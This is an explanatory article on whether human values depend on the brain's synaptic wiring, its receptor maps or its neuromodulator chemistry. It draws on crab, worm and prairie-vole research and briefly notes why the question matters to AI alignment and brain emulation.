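# Do human values live in the brain's wiring or in its neuromodulatory chemistry?

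## Neurons, neuromodulators and the question

Neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain, influence one another in two broad ways. A neuron can send a signal along a fibre to particular other neurons. It can also release a chemical, called a neuromodulator, that spreads through the surrounding tissue and changes the way many neurons respond to other signals. The best-known neuromodulators are dopamine, serotonin and oxytocin. Human values, roughly the things people lastingly care about, presumably depend on the connections between neurons, on neuromodulators, or on both. Which of these is right remains unsettled, partly because the question can mean several different things.

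Both answers seem plausible at first. Popular writing calls oxytocin the "love hormone", and many psychiatric medicines and drugs of abuse act directly on neuromodulators and clearly change what people want and how strongly they want it. But caring about a particular person requires a lasting record of who that person is, and neuroscientists generally think the brain stores long-term memories in the connections between neurons.

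### Fast signals between neighbours

The human brain has more than eighty billion neurons. A typical neuron receives most of its input through dendrites, which branch from its cell body, and sends brief electrical pulses, called action potentials or spikes, down a fibre called the axon. The axon meets the next cell at a synapse, where a tiny gap separates the two. Many nineteenth-century anatomists, including Camillo Golgi, believed that nerve fibres fused into one continuous net, while Santiago Ramón y Cajal held that neurons were separate cells. *Wiring and Volume Transmission*, a review of serotonin signalling, recounts that nobody could see the gap until electron microscopes revealed it in the 1950s.

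*Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission* (Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser, 2024) describes what happens at the gap. A spike arrives at the end of the axon and opens channels that let calcium in. The calcium causes vesicles, which are tiny packets of a chemical called a transmitter, to fuse with the cell's outer membrane and empty into the gap. The transmitter crosses a few tens of nanometres and binds to receptors, which are proteins on the receiving cell that respond to particular chemicals. At a fast synapse, the receptor is usually a channel that opens and lets charged particles through. This typically moves the receiving neuron closer to firing a spike if the transmitter is glutamate, and further from firing if it is GABA. The sequence takes about a millisecond and involves only those two cells.

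Wiring means which neurons connect to which, and how strong each connection is. A complete map of the connections in a nervous system is called a connectome. Experience changes the strength of these connections, or synapses. Intense bursts of activity can strengthen a synapse for a long time, and slow, weak activity can weaken it. This is the main reason for thinking that synapses store memories.

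### Slow signals across a region

Neuromodulators differ from this at nearly every step. The axons that release dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline have swellings, most of which do not face a particular target cell. Özçete and colleagues cite a recent electron-microscope study that found synaptic contacts at only about 1% of the swellings on dopamine axons. The chemical drifts through the fluid between cells until it meets a receptor, neurons take it back up or enzymes break it down. In one region of the cortex, the average distance from a serotonin swelling to the nearest receptors of one type is about 8 micrometres, more than a hundred times the width of a synaptic gap. For neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids that neurons use as signals, the axons and the matching receptors can be millimetres apart. Neuroscientists call this signalling volume transmission.

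The receptors differ too. Most receptors for neuromodulators start a chain of chemical reactions inside the receiving cell rather than acting as channels. Those reactions can change how easily the cell fires, how well its synapses work, and which of its genes are active. The effects often last for seconds or minutes, sometimes much longer. A 2025 review, *Impact of distinct neurotransmitter release modes on neuronal signaling*, describes neuromodulators as chemicals that "bias, gate, or tune" the processing of other inputs and typically do not carry precise moment-to-moment information. For example, they tune gain, which is how strongly a neuron's output changes when its input changes. A brain's modulatory state consists of the levels of all its neuromodulators at a given time.

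This contrast is slightly oversimplified. The same review reports that Yee and colleagues found dopamine can appear in hotspots less than 5 micrometres across, lasting about a tenth of a second, in the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions. Acetylcholine, another modulator, can make dopamine axons fire within a few milliseconds. Glutamate and GABA, the standard fast transmitters, sometimes spill out of their synapses and act at a distance.

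Wiring and chemistry also depend on each other, which makes it harder to choose between them. The neurons that release neuromodulators receive synaptic inputs like any others, so wiring helps determine when the chemicals are released. The chemicals also alter the wiring. For instance, serotonin acting on one type of receptor in the prefrontal cortex weakens excitatory synapses there for a long time. A value could therefore exist because of a chemical that no longer helps maintain it.

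### Six chemicals

Midbrain neurons make most of the brain's dopamine and release it mainly in the striatum, where their axons fill roughly 3% of the volume. Dopamine is involved in movement, motivation and learning from reward, and these neurons fire in bursts when something unexpectedly good happens.

Serotonin comes from the raphe nuclei, clusters of cells in the brainstem whose axons reach nearly everywhere in the brain and spinal cord. Researchers link it to mood, anxiety, sleep and appetite. It acts on at least 14 types of receptor, some that excite neurons and others that inhibit them, so raising serotonin levels has no single effect.

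Noradrenaline (norepinephrine in American usage) is made from dopamine in one chemical step. It comes mostly from a small brainstem nucleus, the locus coeruleus, and helps shift the brain between drowsy, alert and alarmed states. Nerves use acetylcholine as a fast transmitter to make muscles contract. Inside the brain, it acts mainly as a modulator and affects attention and learning.

Oxytocin and vasopressin are neuropeptides made by neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. Each is a chain of nine amino acids, and they differ in only two places because their genes arose from an ancient duplication. At high concentrations, oxytocin also activates vasopressin's receptors. Oxytocin drives the contractions of birth and the release of milk, and it affects parental care, social bonds, appetite and salt balance. Vasopressin makes the body retain water and also influences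 social behaviour.

Describing the chemicals one at a time makes them look more independent than they are. Putnam and Chang (2022), in *Oxytocin does not stand alone*, argue that studying oxytocin in isolation may give an incomplete or even incorrect picture. In a mouse study they cite, researchers deleted oxytocin receptors from the serotonin axons that enter the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in reward. The mice no longer found social contact rewarding, and it would be hard to attribute that loss to oxytocin or serotonin alone.

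### Blood and brain

Some of these chemicals are also hormones, which are signals that travel in the blood. Oxytocin acts as a hormone when the pituitary gland releases it into the bloodstream and as a neuromodulator when neurons release it inside the brain. The blood-brain barrier, a lining of tightly joined cells in the brain's blood vessels, keeps these two supplies mostly separate, though a few small areas of the brain lack it. Fat-soluble hormones such as testosterone and oestrogen cross the barrier much more easily.

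Oxytocin is released into the brain and the blood at different times. Parmaksiz and Kim (2024), in *Navigating Central Oxytocin Transport*, note that when a rat pup suckles, release within the mother's brain comes before release into the blood, whereas after a dose of salt the order reverses. Oxytocin's half-life is three to eight minutes in the blood, less than a minute in brain tissue, and twenty to thirty minutes in the fluid that bathes the brain. Pooled studies found no association between resting levels in the blood and in the brain, though they did find one after stress or after a dose of oxytocin up the nose. Parmaksiz and Kim warn that poor measurement and the mismatched half-lives may partly explain these findings. Either way, a blood test is weak evidence of how much oxytocin a person's brain is using, which matters for the many human studies that relied on one.

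### What counts as a value

Steinert (2023) explains in *Psychology and Value* that most psychologists now distinguish "value", the worth of some object, from "values", the broad goals and principles that guide a person. For a question about brains, it works better to define a value slightly more widely, as something a person is lastingly motivated to bring about or protect, whether or not they have reflected on it.

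The word "lastingly" in that definition excludes passing states. A pang of hunger at noon doesn't qualify because it is gone by one o'clock, but the disposition to seek food when hungry does, because it lasts a lifetime. This favors wiring, since modulator levels can change within seconds and values mostly don't. It doesn't settle the question, though, because a person's typical level of a chemical might hold steady for years, and so might the receptor map, meaning where the receptors for that chemical sit and how densely they are packed.

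The definition also covers at least three different kinds of value. Innate drives, such as the aversion to pain or a baby's attraction to its carers, need little or no learning. Learned likings are attachments to particular people, places and activities, such as a younger brother or a football club, which genes cannot have specified in advance. Endorsed principles, such as the conviction that promises should be kept or that torture is wrong, are usually learned through language, and people can defend them, revise them and feel guilty about breaking them.

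We have no strong reason to expect the same answer for all three. An innate drive might depend heavily on a small group of hypothalamic cells and the peptide they release. A learned liking needs a stored record of its object. A principle needs concepts, and probably language, so it is hard to picture as a level of any chemical. In practice the three are mixed. A father's concern for his daughter is probably part drive, part attachment to her in particular, and part belief about what fathers owe their children.

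### Four jobs

"Live in" is the other vague phrase in the question. If a woman cares about her brother, a component of her brain could contribute to that value in any of four ways.

- It could store the value, holding the fact that he matters to her even while she is asleep or thinking about something else. Destroying a store should abolish the value, and restoring the brain's normal chemistry afterwards should not bring it back.
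- It could teach the value, by supplying the signal that changed her connections over the years when his company went well. If researchers could block such a signal early on, the attachment would fail to form. Blocking it decades later should leave the attachment in place, at least for a while.
- It could switch or scale the value, so that her concern is intense when he is in hospital and faint when she is exhausted. Changing this component should raise or lower her concern quickly, and the effect should fade once the change wears off.
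- It could express the value in action, by turning concern into a phone call or a train journey. A person with complete paralysis has lost much of this machinery and may care as much as ever.

Neuromodulators seem suited to teaching and to switching or scaling. The 2026 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* describes diffuse modulation as turning a local event into a change in the conditions under which the brain handles later information, which is close to switching or scaling. Synapses seem suited to storage. These are starting guesses, and one component could do two jobs, as dopamine may well do by both teaching and scaling.

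Philosophers face a similar ambiguity about desire, which is closely related to value. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, describes three main accounts of what a desire essentially is: something that leads to action, something that makes its satisfaction pleasant, or something that enables a person to learn from reward. The action account is the most widely held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire. On that account, wanting tea is simply being disposed to get some, and any pleasant feelings about tea are side effects. Someone who accepts the action account will look for values in whatever brain systems dispose people to act, while someone who prefers the learning account will look first at the teaching signals. The two could therefore disagree about where values live even if they agreed about every experiment.

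Distinguishing the four jobs doesn't settle that disagreement, but it makes the evidence easier to interpret. If a drug makes volunteers more generous for an afternoon, it affects the scaling or expression of generosity, but the result doesn't show where the brain stores concern for other people. A permanent change in scale is harder to interpret. Two people might store the same concerns and differ only in how much weight they give each one. If a chemical set those weights for life, calling it a volume control would understate its role, because much of the difference between people's values lies in which value takes priority when two conflict.

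Some of the interest in this question comes from AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that reliably pursue goals people would want them to have. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) that compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of justice all stem from a set of innate reactions and drives, located mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The paper presents its account of how people come to care about one another's welfare as a starting point for making an AI care too, if someone builds one that learns in roughly the way a brain does. Others have considered copying a whole human brain into a computer. Both approaches depend on knowing which parts of the brain's workings to reproduce. If neuromodulators are needed only for learning kindness, an adult brain might be copied without them, but a system that has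 to learn kindness from scratch would need some equivalent. If kindness also depends on neuromodulators from minute to minute, even a perfect connectome would leave out something kindness requires.

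## How neuromodulators change what a fixed circuit does

Researchers can't hold every connection in a human brain constant, change the chemistry, and record what each neuron does, but they can come much closer in small animals. The clearest results come from a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls the stomach in crabs and lobsters, and from *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons. These animals have nothing like moral principles, but in both cases researchers know the wiring almost completely, so they can check how much of the neurons' activity the wiring explains.

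### From a released molecule to a new rhythm

The cluster in crabs and lobsters is called the stomatogastric ganglion. Part of it, the pyloric circuit, drives the muscles that pump and filter food through the rear of the foregut. In lobsters this circuit has 14 neurons of six types, and experimenters can recognise each neuron from one animal to the next. Eve Marder, Allen Selverston and their colleagues worked out all the connections. Every chemical synapse in the circuit is inhibitory, and some neurons also share electrical junctions that pass current directly between them. The neurons fire bursts in a three-part order that repeats every second or two.

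In *Mechanisms for Neuromodulation of Biological Neural Networks* (1989), Harris-Warrick traced several neuromodulators through this circuit, starting with their release. More than 100 axons enter the ganglion from elsewhere in the nervous system, and many release two or more chemicals. Some neurons that sense muscle stretch, for example, release both acetylcholine and serotonin. The acetylcholine excites its targets for a fraction of a second, while the effects of the serotonin last from many seconds to minutes. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) reports that more than thirty substances modulate the ganglion.

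The chemicals diffuse among the cells and bind to any matching receptors they reach. Some neurons responded only to the serotonin from the stretch sensors, and one responded only to the acetylcholine.

When a neuromodulator binds to its receptor, it sets off reactions inside the cell, often through a small molecule called cyclic AMP, which can lead to changes in the channels that control the cell's electrical behaviour. Harris-Warrick's group bypassed the receptors by applying forskolin, a drug that raises cyclic AMP. Before the drug, one neuron only paused when the researchers inhibited it. Afterwards, the same inhibitory pulse made it pause and then fire a burst.

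The same chemical can have opposite effects on neighbouring cells. In a circuit of 14 cells, researchers isolated each neuron by killing or chemically silencing the cells around it, then added dopamine. One type of neuron began firing in rhythmic bursts, two types fell silent, and the rest fired steadily. So even in a circuit this small, dopamine can't be classed as simply excitatory or inhibitory. A later review, *Dopamine*, reports that dopamine affects every aspect of the circuit, including several membrane currents, the strength of synapses, and the part of the axon where spikes begin.

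These changes in single cells also change how the circuit behaves. A modulator can bring a silent neuron into the rhythm or remove an active one. It can also make a synapse many times stronger or weaker, and in one case it reverses the effect of one cell on another. These two cells are connected by both an inhibitory synapse and an electrical junction, which have opposing effects. Dopamine weakens the inhibition, so activity in the first cell excites the second. Octopamine, an invertebrate relative of noradrenaline, strengthens the inhibition, so the same activity suppresses the second cell.

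Modulators can also give a neuron abilities it otherwise lacks. A brief pulse of current into one stomatogastric neuron normally causes a small voltage change, too weak to trigger a spike. After the stretch sensors have been active, the same pulse sets off a burst of spikes that outlasts the pulse by seconds.

In an experiment on the whole pyloric circuit, Harris-Warrick's group blocked the nerve that carries modulators into the ganglion, and the rhythm usually stopped. Adding dopamine, serotonin or octopamine started it again. Although the connections stayed the same, each chemical produced a rhythm with its own speed, timing between cells and set of active neurons.

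Pouring a chemical over a ganglion may be unlike anything that happens in a living lobster. Harris-Warrick partly addressed this concern by stimulating the stretch sensors directly, and found that naturally released serotonin had similarly varied effects on different cells. The rhythm also does not always depend on modulators. In *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal*, Hamood, Haddad and colleagues (2015) found that crabs' circuits still worked after their modulatory inputs were cut off, but the rhythm slowed and its timing shifted within thirty minutes, and these changes persisted.

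Living animals also receive many modulators at once. *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation* (2025) notes that hormones circulate in mixtures that change with an animal's behaviour, yet few experimenters have exposed a well-understood circuit to a complete natural mixture. The study addresses this gap using crabs in different feeding states. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* (2024) reports that applying several modulators together at moderate concentrations made the rhythms of different crabs more alike.

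Marder's review *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012) concludes that the connectome provides only "a minimal structure", from which modulators construct the working circuits. The stomach experiments support this, but "minimal" may understate the wiring's role. All the rhythms the ganglion produced were rhythms for moving a stomach. The chemicals determined which rhythm occurred, but only among those the wiring made possible.

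### The same rhythm from different circuits

A single circuit can produce many rhythms, and Prinz, Bucher and Marder argued in 2004 that different circuits can also produce the same one. They built a simplified computer model of the pyloric circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. Each synapse could take one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving cell, and each neuron came in five or six versions with different electrical properties. They simulated every combination, 20,250,000 circuits in total.

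About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. The team then compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measures such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. On all 15 measures, 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, fell within the normal range. Among these circuits, six of the seven synapses varied across the whole range of strengths tested, while the seventh almost always had to be weak.

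Connection strengths still matter, since nearly 98% of the combinations failed. Success depended on how the strengths and the properties of the neurons fitted together. A strong synapse in one place could make up for a weak one elsewhere.

Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulated circuits is good evidence about how animals build real ones. That criticism seems fair, because a circuit that works in a computer may never develop in a lobster. But more recent models show the same kind of flexibility. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (May 2026) describes a group of simulated circuits that all produced the same type of pyloric rhythm, even though seven of their 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of the allowed values. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in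 synaptic than intrinsic* (2025) reports that the modelled rhythm survives changes to synapses better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties, which a connectome doesn't record.

The 2004 simulations tested each circuit under only one chemical condition. Two circuits that produce matching rhythms under that condition might respond differently to a modulator, because it acts on parts that differ between them. Requiring a circuit to respond properly to many modulators would probably rule out many of the 452,516. By analogy, two people who are equally kind when calm could have quite different brains, and the difference might show only under stress or exhaustion. This is speculation, but the crab models give some reason to take it seriously.

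### What the worm's wiring leaves out

Researchers published a nearly complete connectome of *C. elegans* in the mid-1980s. It helped them find which neurons do what, but it proved surprisingly hard to interpret. The neurons that sense a touch on the tail make 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neuron, but only one of those classes is essential for the worm to move away. That class is linked to the touch sensors by only two chemical synapses and two electrical junctions, so nobody could have identified it by counting connections.

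Another of the worm's sensory neurons, ADL, detects a pheromone, a chemical that other worms give off. Its chemical synapses drive the worm away from the pheromone, while its electrical junctions promote gathering with other worms. The wiring supports both reactions, but a neuropeptide receptor called NPR-1 can silence the gathering circuit without disrupting the sensory neurons' other functions. So whether a worm gathers with others depends partly on a receptor that the wiring diagram doesn't show.

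*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps the worm's neuropeptide signals to complement the map of its synapses. The team took 92 pairings in which a peptide activated a receptor at low concentrations from an earlier laboratory screen. They used gene-expression data to find which neurons make each peptide and each receptor, and anatomical data to find where each neuron's fibres run. The map links two neurons if one makes a peptide, the other has the receptor for it, and the peptide could plausibly drift between them.

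The team had to decide how far a peptide could plausibly drift. They first considered a strict rule under which peptides reach only neurons that touch the releasing cell. But 21 of the 23 receptors they checked were found on at least one neuron that touched no source of the receptor's peptide, so they concentrated on two looser rules under which peptides could travel within a bundle of fibres or a region of the body.

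Even under the stricter of those two rules, the peptide map contains about 34% of all possible links between neurons, compared with 2.5% for the map of synapses. Only 1,522 pairs of neurons have both kinds of link, which is 5% of the pairs that peptides connect. Still, the two maps overlap more than they would by chance. Roughly two-thirds of the worm's 2,300 or so synaptically connected pairs could also communicate by peptide, about twice the rate for pairs in general.

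Some neurons appear isolated in the map of synapses but well connected in the map of peptide signaling. The worm's two CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, but the peptide map links them to much of the nervous system, and they are among the very few neurons whose destruction kills the worm. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) had earlier mapped signaling by dopamine, serotonin and similar chemicals. Unlike the peptide map, that map has a handful of neurons broadcasting to many others.

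Maps like these show which signals are possible. A neuron that makes a peptide might rarely release it, or too little might reach other neurons to affect them. To find out which signals actually pass between neurons, researchers have to stimulate some neurons and record how others respond.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when active. In 113 of these worms, they switched on one neuron every thirty seconds and recorded how the rest reacted. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. Under a strict statistical test, 1,310 pairs showed a reliable response.

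The researchers then simulated the responses expected from the connectome, including those through indirect routes. The wiring did carry some information, since pairs of neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond than pairs without one. But the simulation predicted how strongly each neuron would respond less accurately than guessing the average every time. When the team adjusted the strength of each connection, and whether it excited or inhibited, to best fit the measurements, the match improved but was still poor.

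Signals sent outside synapses explained part of the gap. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release peptides and several other modulators, and the measurements agreed somewhat better with the wiring. They also found 53 pairs of neurons that responded in ordinary worms but not in the mutants, which suggests that those pairs communicate entirely outside synapses. One neuron, RID, makes only a few weak synapses but reliably activated three types of neuron that carry receptors for its peptides. In the mutants, these responses shrank or vanished.

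Many of these signals were fast. In the worm, neuropeptides sometimes triggered activity within a second, much as an ordinary transmitter would, although they are better known for slowly adjusting how other signals work.

This result has several limits. The match between wiring and activity was still poor in the mutants, so missing modulators can't be the whole explanation. The simulation also relied on assumptions about timing and how neurons respond, some of which may be wrong. The engineered worms crawled at less than a fifth of normal speed, and the researchers immobilised them for the recordings. A peptide can cross a worm's head quickly, but diffusion across a human brain would take far longer, and Randi and colleagues warn that peptide signals in mammals may be slower, weaker or more local.

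Later modelling has narrowed the gap in places. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (December 2025) reproduces the activity of a core group of neurons that control forward and backward crawling. The gap remains for the head as a whole. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (September 2026) used a wiring-based simulation to group neurons, and the groups differed meaningfully from those that other researchers had derived from measured signals. One reason may be that the simulation left out signalling beyond the synapse, but the two sets of neurons didn't match exactly and a direct comparison wasn't possible.

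### Where the receptors sit

The evidence so far suggests that a modulator's effect depends heavily on which cells can detect it. A small calculation illustrates this, using numbers that don't come from any animal.

Suppose an animal meets a stranger and can either approach or attack. Each action has a drive, and the stronger drive wins. Neuromodulators tune gain, and the simplest way to write that is to multiply:

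drive = weight × (1 + *m* × *r*)

The weight is the strength of the wiring behind the action, *m* is the level of the modulator, and *r* is the density of its receptors on the neurons for that action. In this example, approach has a weight of 0.5 and attack has a weight of 0.6.

| Modulator level (*m*) | Receptors on approach (*r*) | Receptors on attack (*r*) | Approach drive | Attack drive | Winner |
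|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | any | 0.5 | 0.6 | Attack |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.6 | Approach |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Attack |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | Attack |

Without the modulator, the animal attacks. If the modulator is present and only the approach neurons have receptors for it, the animal approaches. Moving those receptors to the attack neurons makes it attack more forcefully than it did without the modulator, even though the wiring and the amount of modulator stay the same.

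In the last row, both actions have the same density of receptors, so the modulator multiplies both drives by the same amount and attack stays ahead however high the modulator's level goes. In this simple model, a chemical can change an animal's priorities only if its receptors are unevenly spread. Its level matters too, because with receptors on approach alone, approach wins only once *m* rises above 0.4.

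So anyone asking where values live has to consider the receptor map as well as the wiring and the modulatory state. The map doesn't fit neatly with either. Like the wiring, it is a physical structure that remains when the chemical is absent, but it has no effect until the chemical arrives, and standard connectomes mostly leave it out. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) note in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that electron microscopy, the usual way of mapping connections, captures very little about which receptors a cell has.

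Distinguishing the receptor map from the wiring makes the claim that values live in the wiring testable, because an experimenter can change a receptor without changing which neurons connect. Someone could object that the receptor map is part of the wiring, since the strength of an ordinary synapse also depends on receptors. That would be right if "wiring" meant every lasting physical feature of the brain, but then the claim would mean little more than that values last.

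Evolution seems to have changed where receptors are found. *Divergence in neuronal signaling pathways despite conserved neuronal identity among Caenorhabditis species* (2025) compared *C. elegans* with related worms. The species have the same types of neuron, but they differ in which neurons make particular peptides and even more in which neurons make the receptors. Closely related species of vole also differ in where they have receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin.

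Of the four jobs a brain component can do for a value, the receptor map could therefore serve as the store. In the illustration, the animal has a lasting tendency to approach strangers when the modulator rises, and that tendency depends on where the receptors are. The modulator itself acts as the switch. A receptor map could store an innate drive this way, but attachment to one particular person is harder to explain, because the receptors would have to be located selectively on the neurons that represent that person.

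The formula only allows modulators to turn drives up, but in the lobster they also silence cells, reverse the effect of a connection and make steady neurons fire in bursts. The formula also assumes that cells respond differently only because their receptors differ. *Does Differential Receptor Distribution Underlie Variable Responses to a Neuropeptide* (2021), a study of the lobster heart, lists other possible reasons: other modulators being present, differences in the neurons' own electrical properties, and how active the network already was. Even a complete receptor map would not be enough to predict what a dose of a chemical will do.

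### Doya's proposal about learning

Neuromodulators change how a circuit behaves in the moment. In 2002 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that they also control how the brain learns. His proposal borrows from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with programs that learn from reward. Such a program estimates how much reward to expect in each situation and corrects the estimate after each experience. How well it learns depends on a few settings, usually called hyperparameters, which a programmer often has to tune by hand.

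An early statement of the idea from ATR, a Japanese research institute, observes that even very primitive animals adapt to new surroundings with nobody to tune them. Something in the brain must adjust the settings, and modulators are a natural candidate because a few small groups of cells send them almost everywhere. Doya gave each of the four main chemicals a role:

- Dopamine carries the reward prediction error, the gap between the reward received and the reward expected.
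- Serotonin sets how far ahead the learner looks. Programs usually do this with a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay.
- Noradrenaline sets how randomly the learner chooses, and so how often it tries something other than the apparent best option.
- Acetylcholine sets the learning rate, which is how much a new experience changes the old estimate.

Settings like these could make a large difference to what someone pursues. A father might care about both his own comfort now and his daughter's prospects in ten years. A benefit ten years away counts for about 35% of its full worth with a discount factor of 0.9 per year, and about 90% with a factor of 0.99. Changing that number could change which concern he acts on without altering his brain's record of either.

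Changing how random an animal's choices are, by contrast, leaves its preference the same. In a standard formula for choosing between two actions, the probability of taking the stronger one depends on the gap in strength between them multiplied by a setting for consistency. The animal in the illustration, whose drives are 0.75 for approach and 0.6 for attack, approaches about 54% of the time if the setting is 1 and about 95% of the time if it is 20. An observer would find its preference much easier to see at the higher setting.

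The general idea has lasted well. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, in an online textbook from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, still presents neuromodulators as candidates for broadcasting signals and regulating global parameters of brain function. Of the four assignments, dopamine's has the strongest support.

The other three are less secure, partly because rival theories use the same mathematics. Some theorists cast serotonin as an opponent to dopamine rather than as the setting for patience. In this view, a learner that tracks its long-run average reward needs a signal that opposes dopamine, and serotonin might supply it. *Neuromodulation*, a summary of one group's research from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, describes modulators as representing prediction errors, average reward or kinds of uncertainty. It says that new methods for measuring and manipulating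 these chemicals are expected to clarify the old controversies, which implies that they remain open.

A deeper problem for Doya's scheme is that receptors are spread unevenly across the brain, while the scheme works best if each chemical has roughly the same effect everywhere. *The Neuromodulatory Role of the Noradrenergic and Cholinergic Systems* (2022) concludes that this unevenness, and the different effects that noradrenaline and acetylcholine have in different places and at different times, make it hard to generalise about either system. A rise in noradrenaline might make choices more random through its effect on one region while sharpening perception through its effect on another. Doya's roles are probably best read as describing what each chemical does in some circuits, some of the time.

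## Oxytocin and vasopressin in animal bonds

The drive to bond with a mate may be an example of an innate drive stored in the placement of receptors. Prairie voles, small rodents from the grasslands of central North America, form lasting bonds with their mates. Several closely related voles, which have their receptors distributed differently, don't. Prairie voles that researchers bred without working oxytocin receptors still bonded, even though decades of drug experiments had seemed to show that the species needs oxytocin to bond.

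### Measuring a bond

Berendzen and Manoli (2022), in *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment*, estimate that only 4 to 9% of mammal species live in lasting pairs. Laboratory mice and rats don't, so researchers turned to voles. In the wild, trappers often catch the same male and female prairie vole together, but they usually catch meadow voles, a related species that doesn't form pairs, one at a time. According to Nuccio, Grippo and Singh (2026), in *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, both prairie vole parents care for the pups, and grown offspring often stay in the nest and help. Some prairie voles mate outside the pair, so "monogamous" here means living together rather than sexual fidelity.

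The standard laboratory measure is the partner preference test. Researchers house a male and a female together for a set time, called the cohabitation. They then put one of them, the subject, in a three-chambered enclosure with its partner tethered at one end and an unfamiliar animal of the partner's sex tethered at the other. The subject can move freely, usually for three hours. The researchers record how long it huddles side by side with each animal, and a bonded prairie vole spends most of that time with its partner.

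To pass this test, a vole has to remember which animal is its partner, so it needs a learned preference for that animal as well as any innate drive to be near other voles.

The test has two weaknesses. The difference it measures could arise because a vole likes its partner or because it avoids strangers, and *Selectivity and Sociality*, a review of vole relationships, notes that these can be hard to tell apart. The result also depends on how long the voles cohabited, which varies between laboratories from an hour to several days.

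### What the drugs did

In the classic experiment, which Nuccio and colleagues describe, researchers infused oxytocin into a fluid-filled cavity in the brains of female prairie voles, and the females came to prefer the male they were with over a stranger. When the researchers also infused a drug that blocks oxytocin receptors, no preference formed. Mating normally speeds up bonding, but infused oxytocin can produce a preference in voles that haven't mated.

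Vasopressin has similar effects. In males, blocking one of its receptors, V1a, before mating can prevent the preference for the partner and the aggression that bonded voles show towards strangers. Lowering the number of V1a receptors in the ventral pallidum, another part of the brain's reward circuitry, weakened males' preference for a partner but didn't change how they cared for other voles' pups. Johnson, Zweig and colleagues (2024) report in *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* that either peptide can promote bonding in both sexes, though males need less vasopressin than oxytocin.

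Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens also affects bonding. It helps a bond form when it binds to one family of receptors and prevents one from forming when it binds to another, so the effect again depends on the receptor as well as the chemical. The stress hormone corticosterone prevented female voles from forming new bonds but left established bonds intact. This fits the idea that chemistry can disrupt the learning of a bond more easily than its storage, although one hormone can't show that this holds generally.

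The receptor maps seemed to explain why only some species bond. In prairie voles, oxytocin receptors are densest in areas tied to reward, including the nucleus accumbens and part of the prefrontal cortex. In montane voles, which don't pair up, the receptors are concentrated in other areas, including parts of the hypothalamus and amygdala that help control innate sexual behaviour, as *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals* recounts. On this account, mating releases oxytocin in both species, but in montane voles it doesn't strongly affect the circuits that could make a particular partner rewarding.

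Individual prairie voles differ in a similar way. Barrett, Arambula and Young (2015), in *The oxytocin system promotes resilience to the effects of neonatal isolation*, isolated female pups for three hours a day during their first two weeks. As adults, these females were worse at forming a partner preference, although their oxytocin receptor density was normal. Among the isolated females, those with more of these receptors in the nucleus accumbens spent more of their time huddling with their partner. This is a correlation, but other researchers have used viruses to raise or lower the number of receptors in particular regions of prairie voles' brains. Berendzen and Manoli report that the effects matched those of drugs that activate or block the receptors.

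The comparison between species is weaker evidence than it first appears. Prairie and montane voles differ in many genes, so the receptor map may be only one of several causes of their different bonding. Meadow voles, which don't form lasting attachments to mates, can still become attached to particular individuals. In *Social selectivity and social motivation in voles*, Beery, Lopez and colleagues (2021) found that female meadow voles, like female prairie voles, worked harder to reach a familiar animal than an unfamiliar one, whatever its sex.

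### Voles born without the receptor

In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (2023), Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable the oxytocin receptor gene in vole embryos. They bred three lines, each with a different mutation, which made an accidental change elsewhere in the genome a less likely explanation for the results. To check that the receptor was gone, they applied a radioactive compound that binds to it. The compound bound to brain tissue from ordinary voles but not from the mutants.

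The team housed each vole with an ordinary animal of the opposite sex for seven days and then ran the partner preference test. The sample was large for this field, with 106 voles without the receptor and 106 ordinary ones across the three lines. In all three lines, males and females without the receptor preferred their partners about as strongly as ordinary voles did. Every group except the males of one line also attacked strangers more than partners, but that group had only eight animals.

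Mothers without the receptor gave birth and nursed, though fewer of their pups survived to weaning and the survivors weighed less. This too was surprising, because mice without the receptor can't release milk and lose all their pups. Devanand Manoli, whose laboratory led the work, told Drug Discovery News that the team had expected the genetic results to match the drug results. Horie and colleagues separately bred voles without the receptor. They didn't test pair bonds, but most of the other social behaviours they examined were normal.

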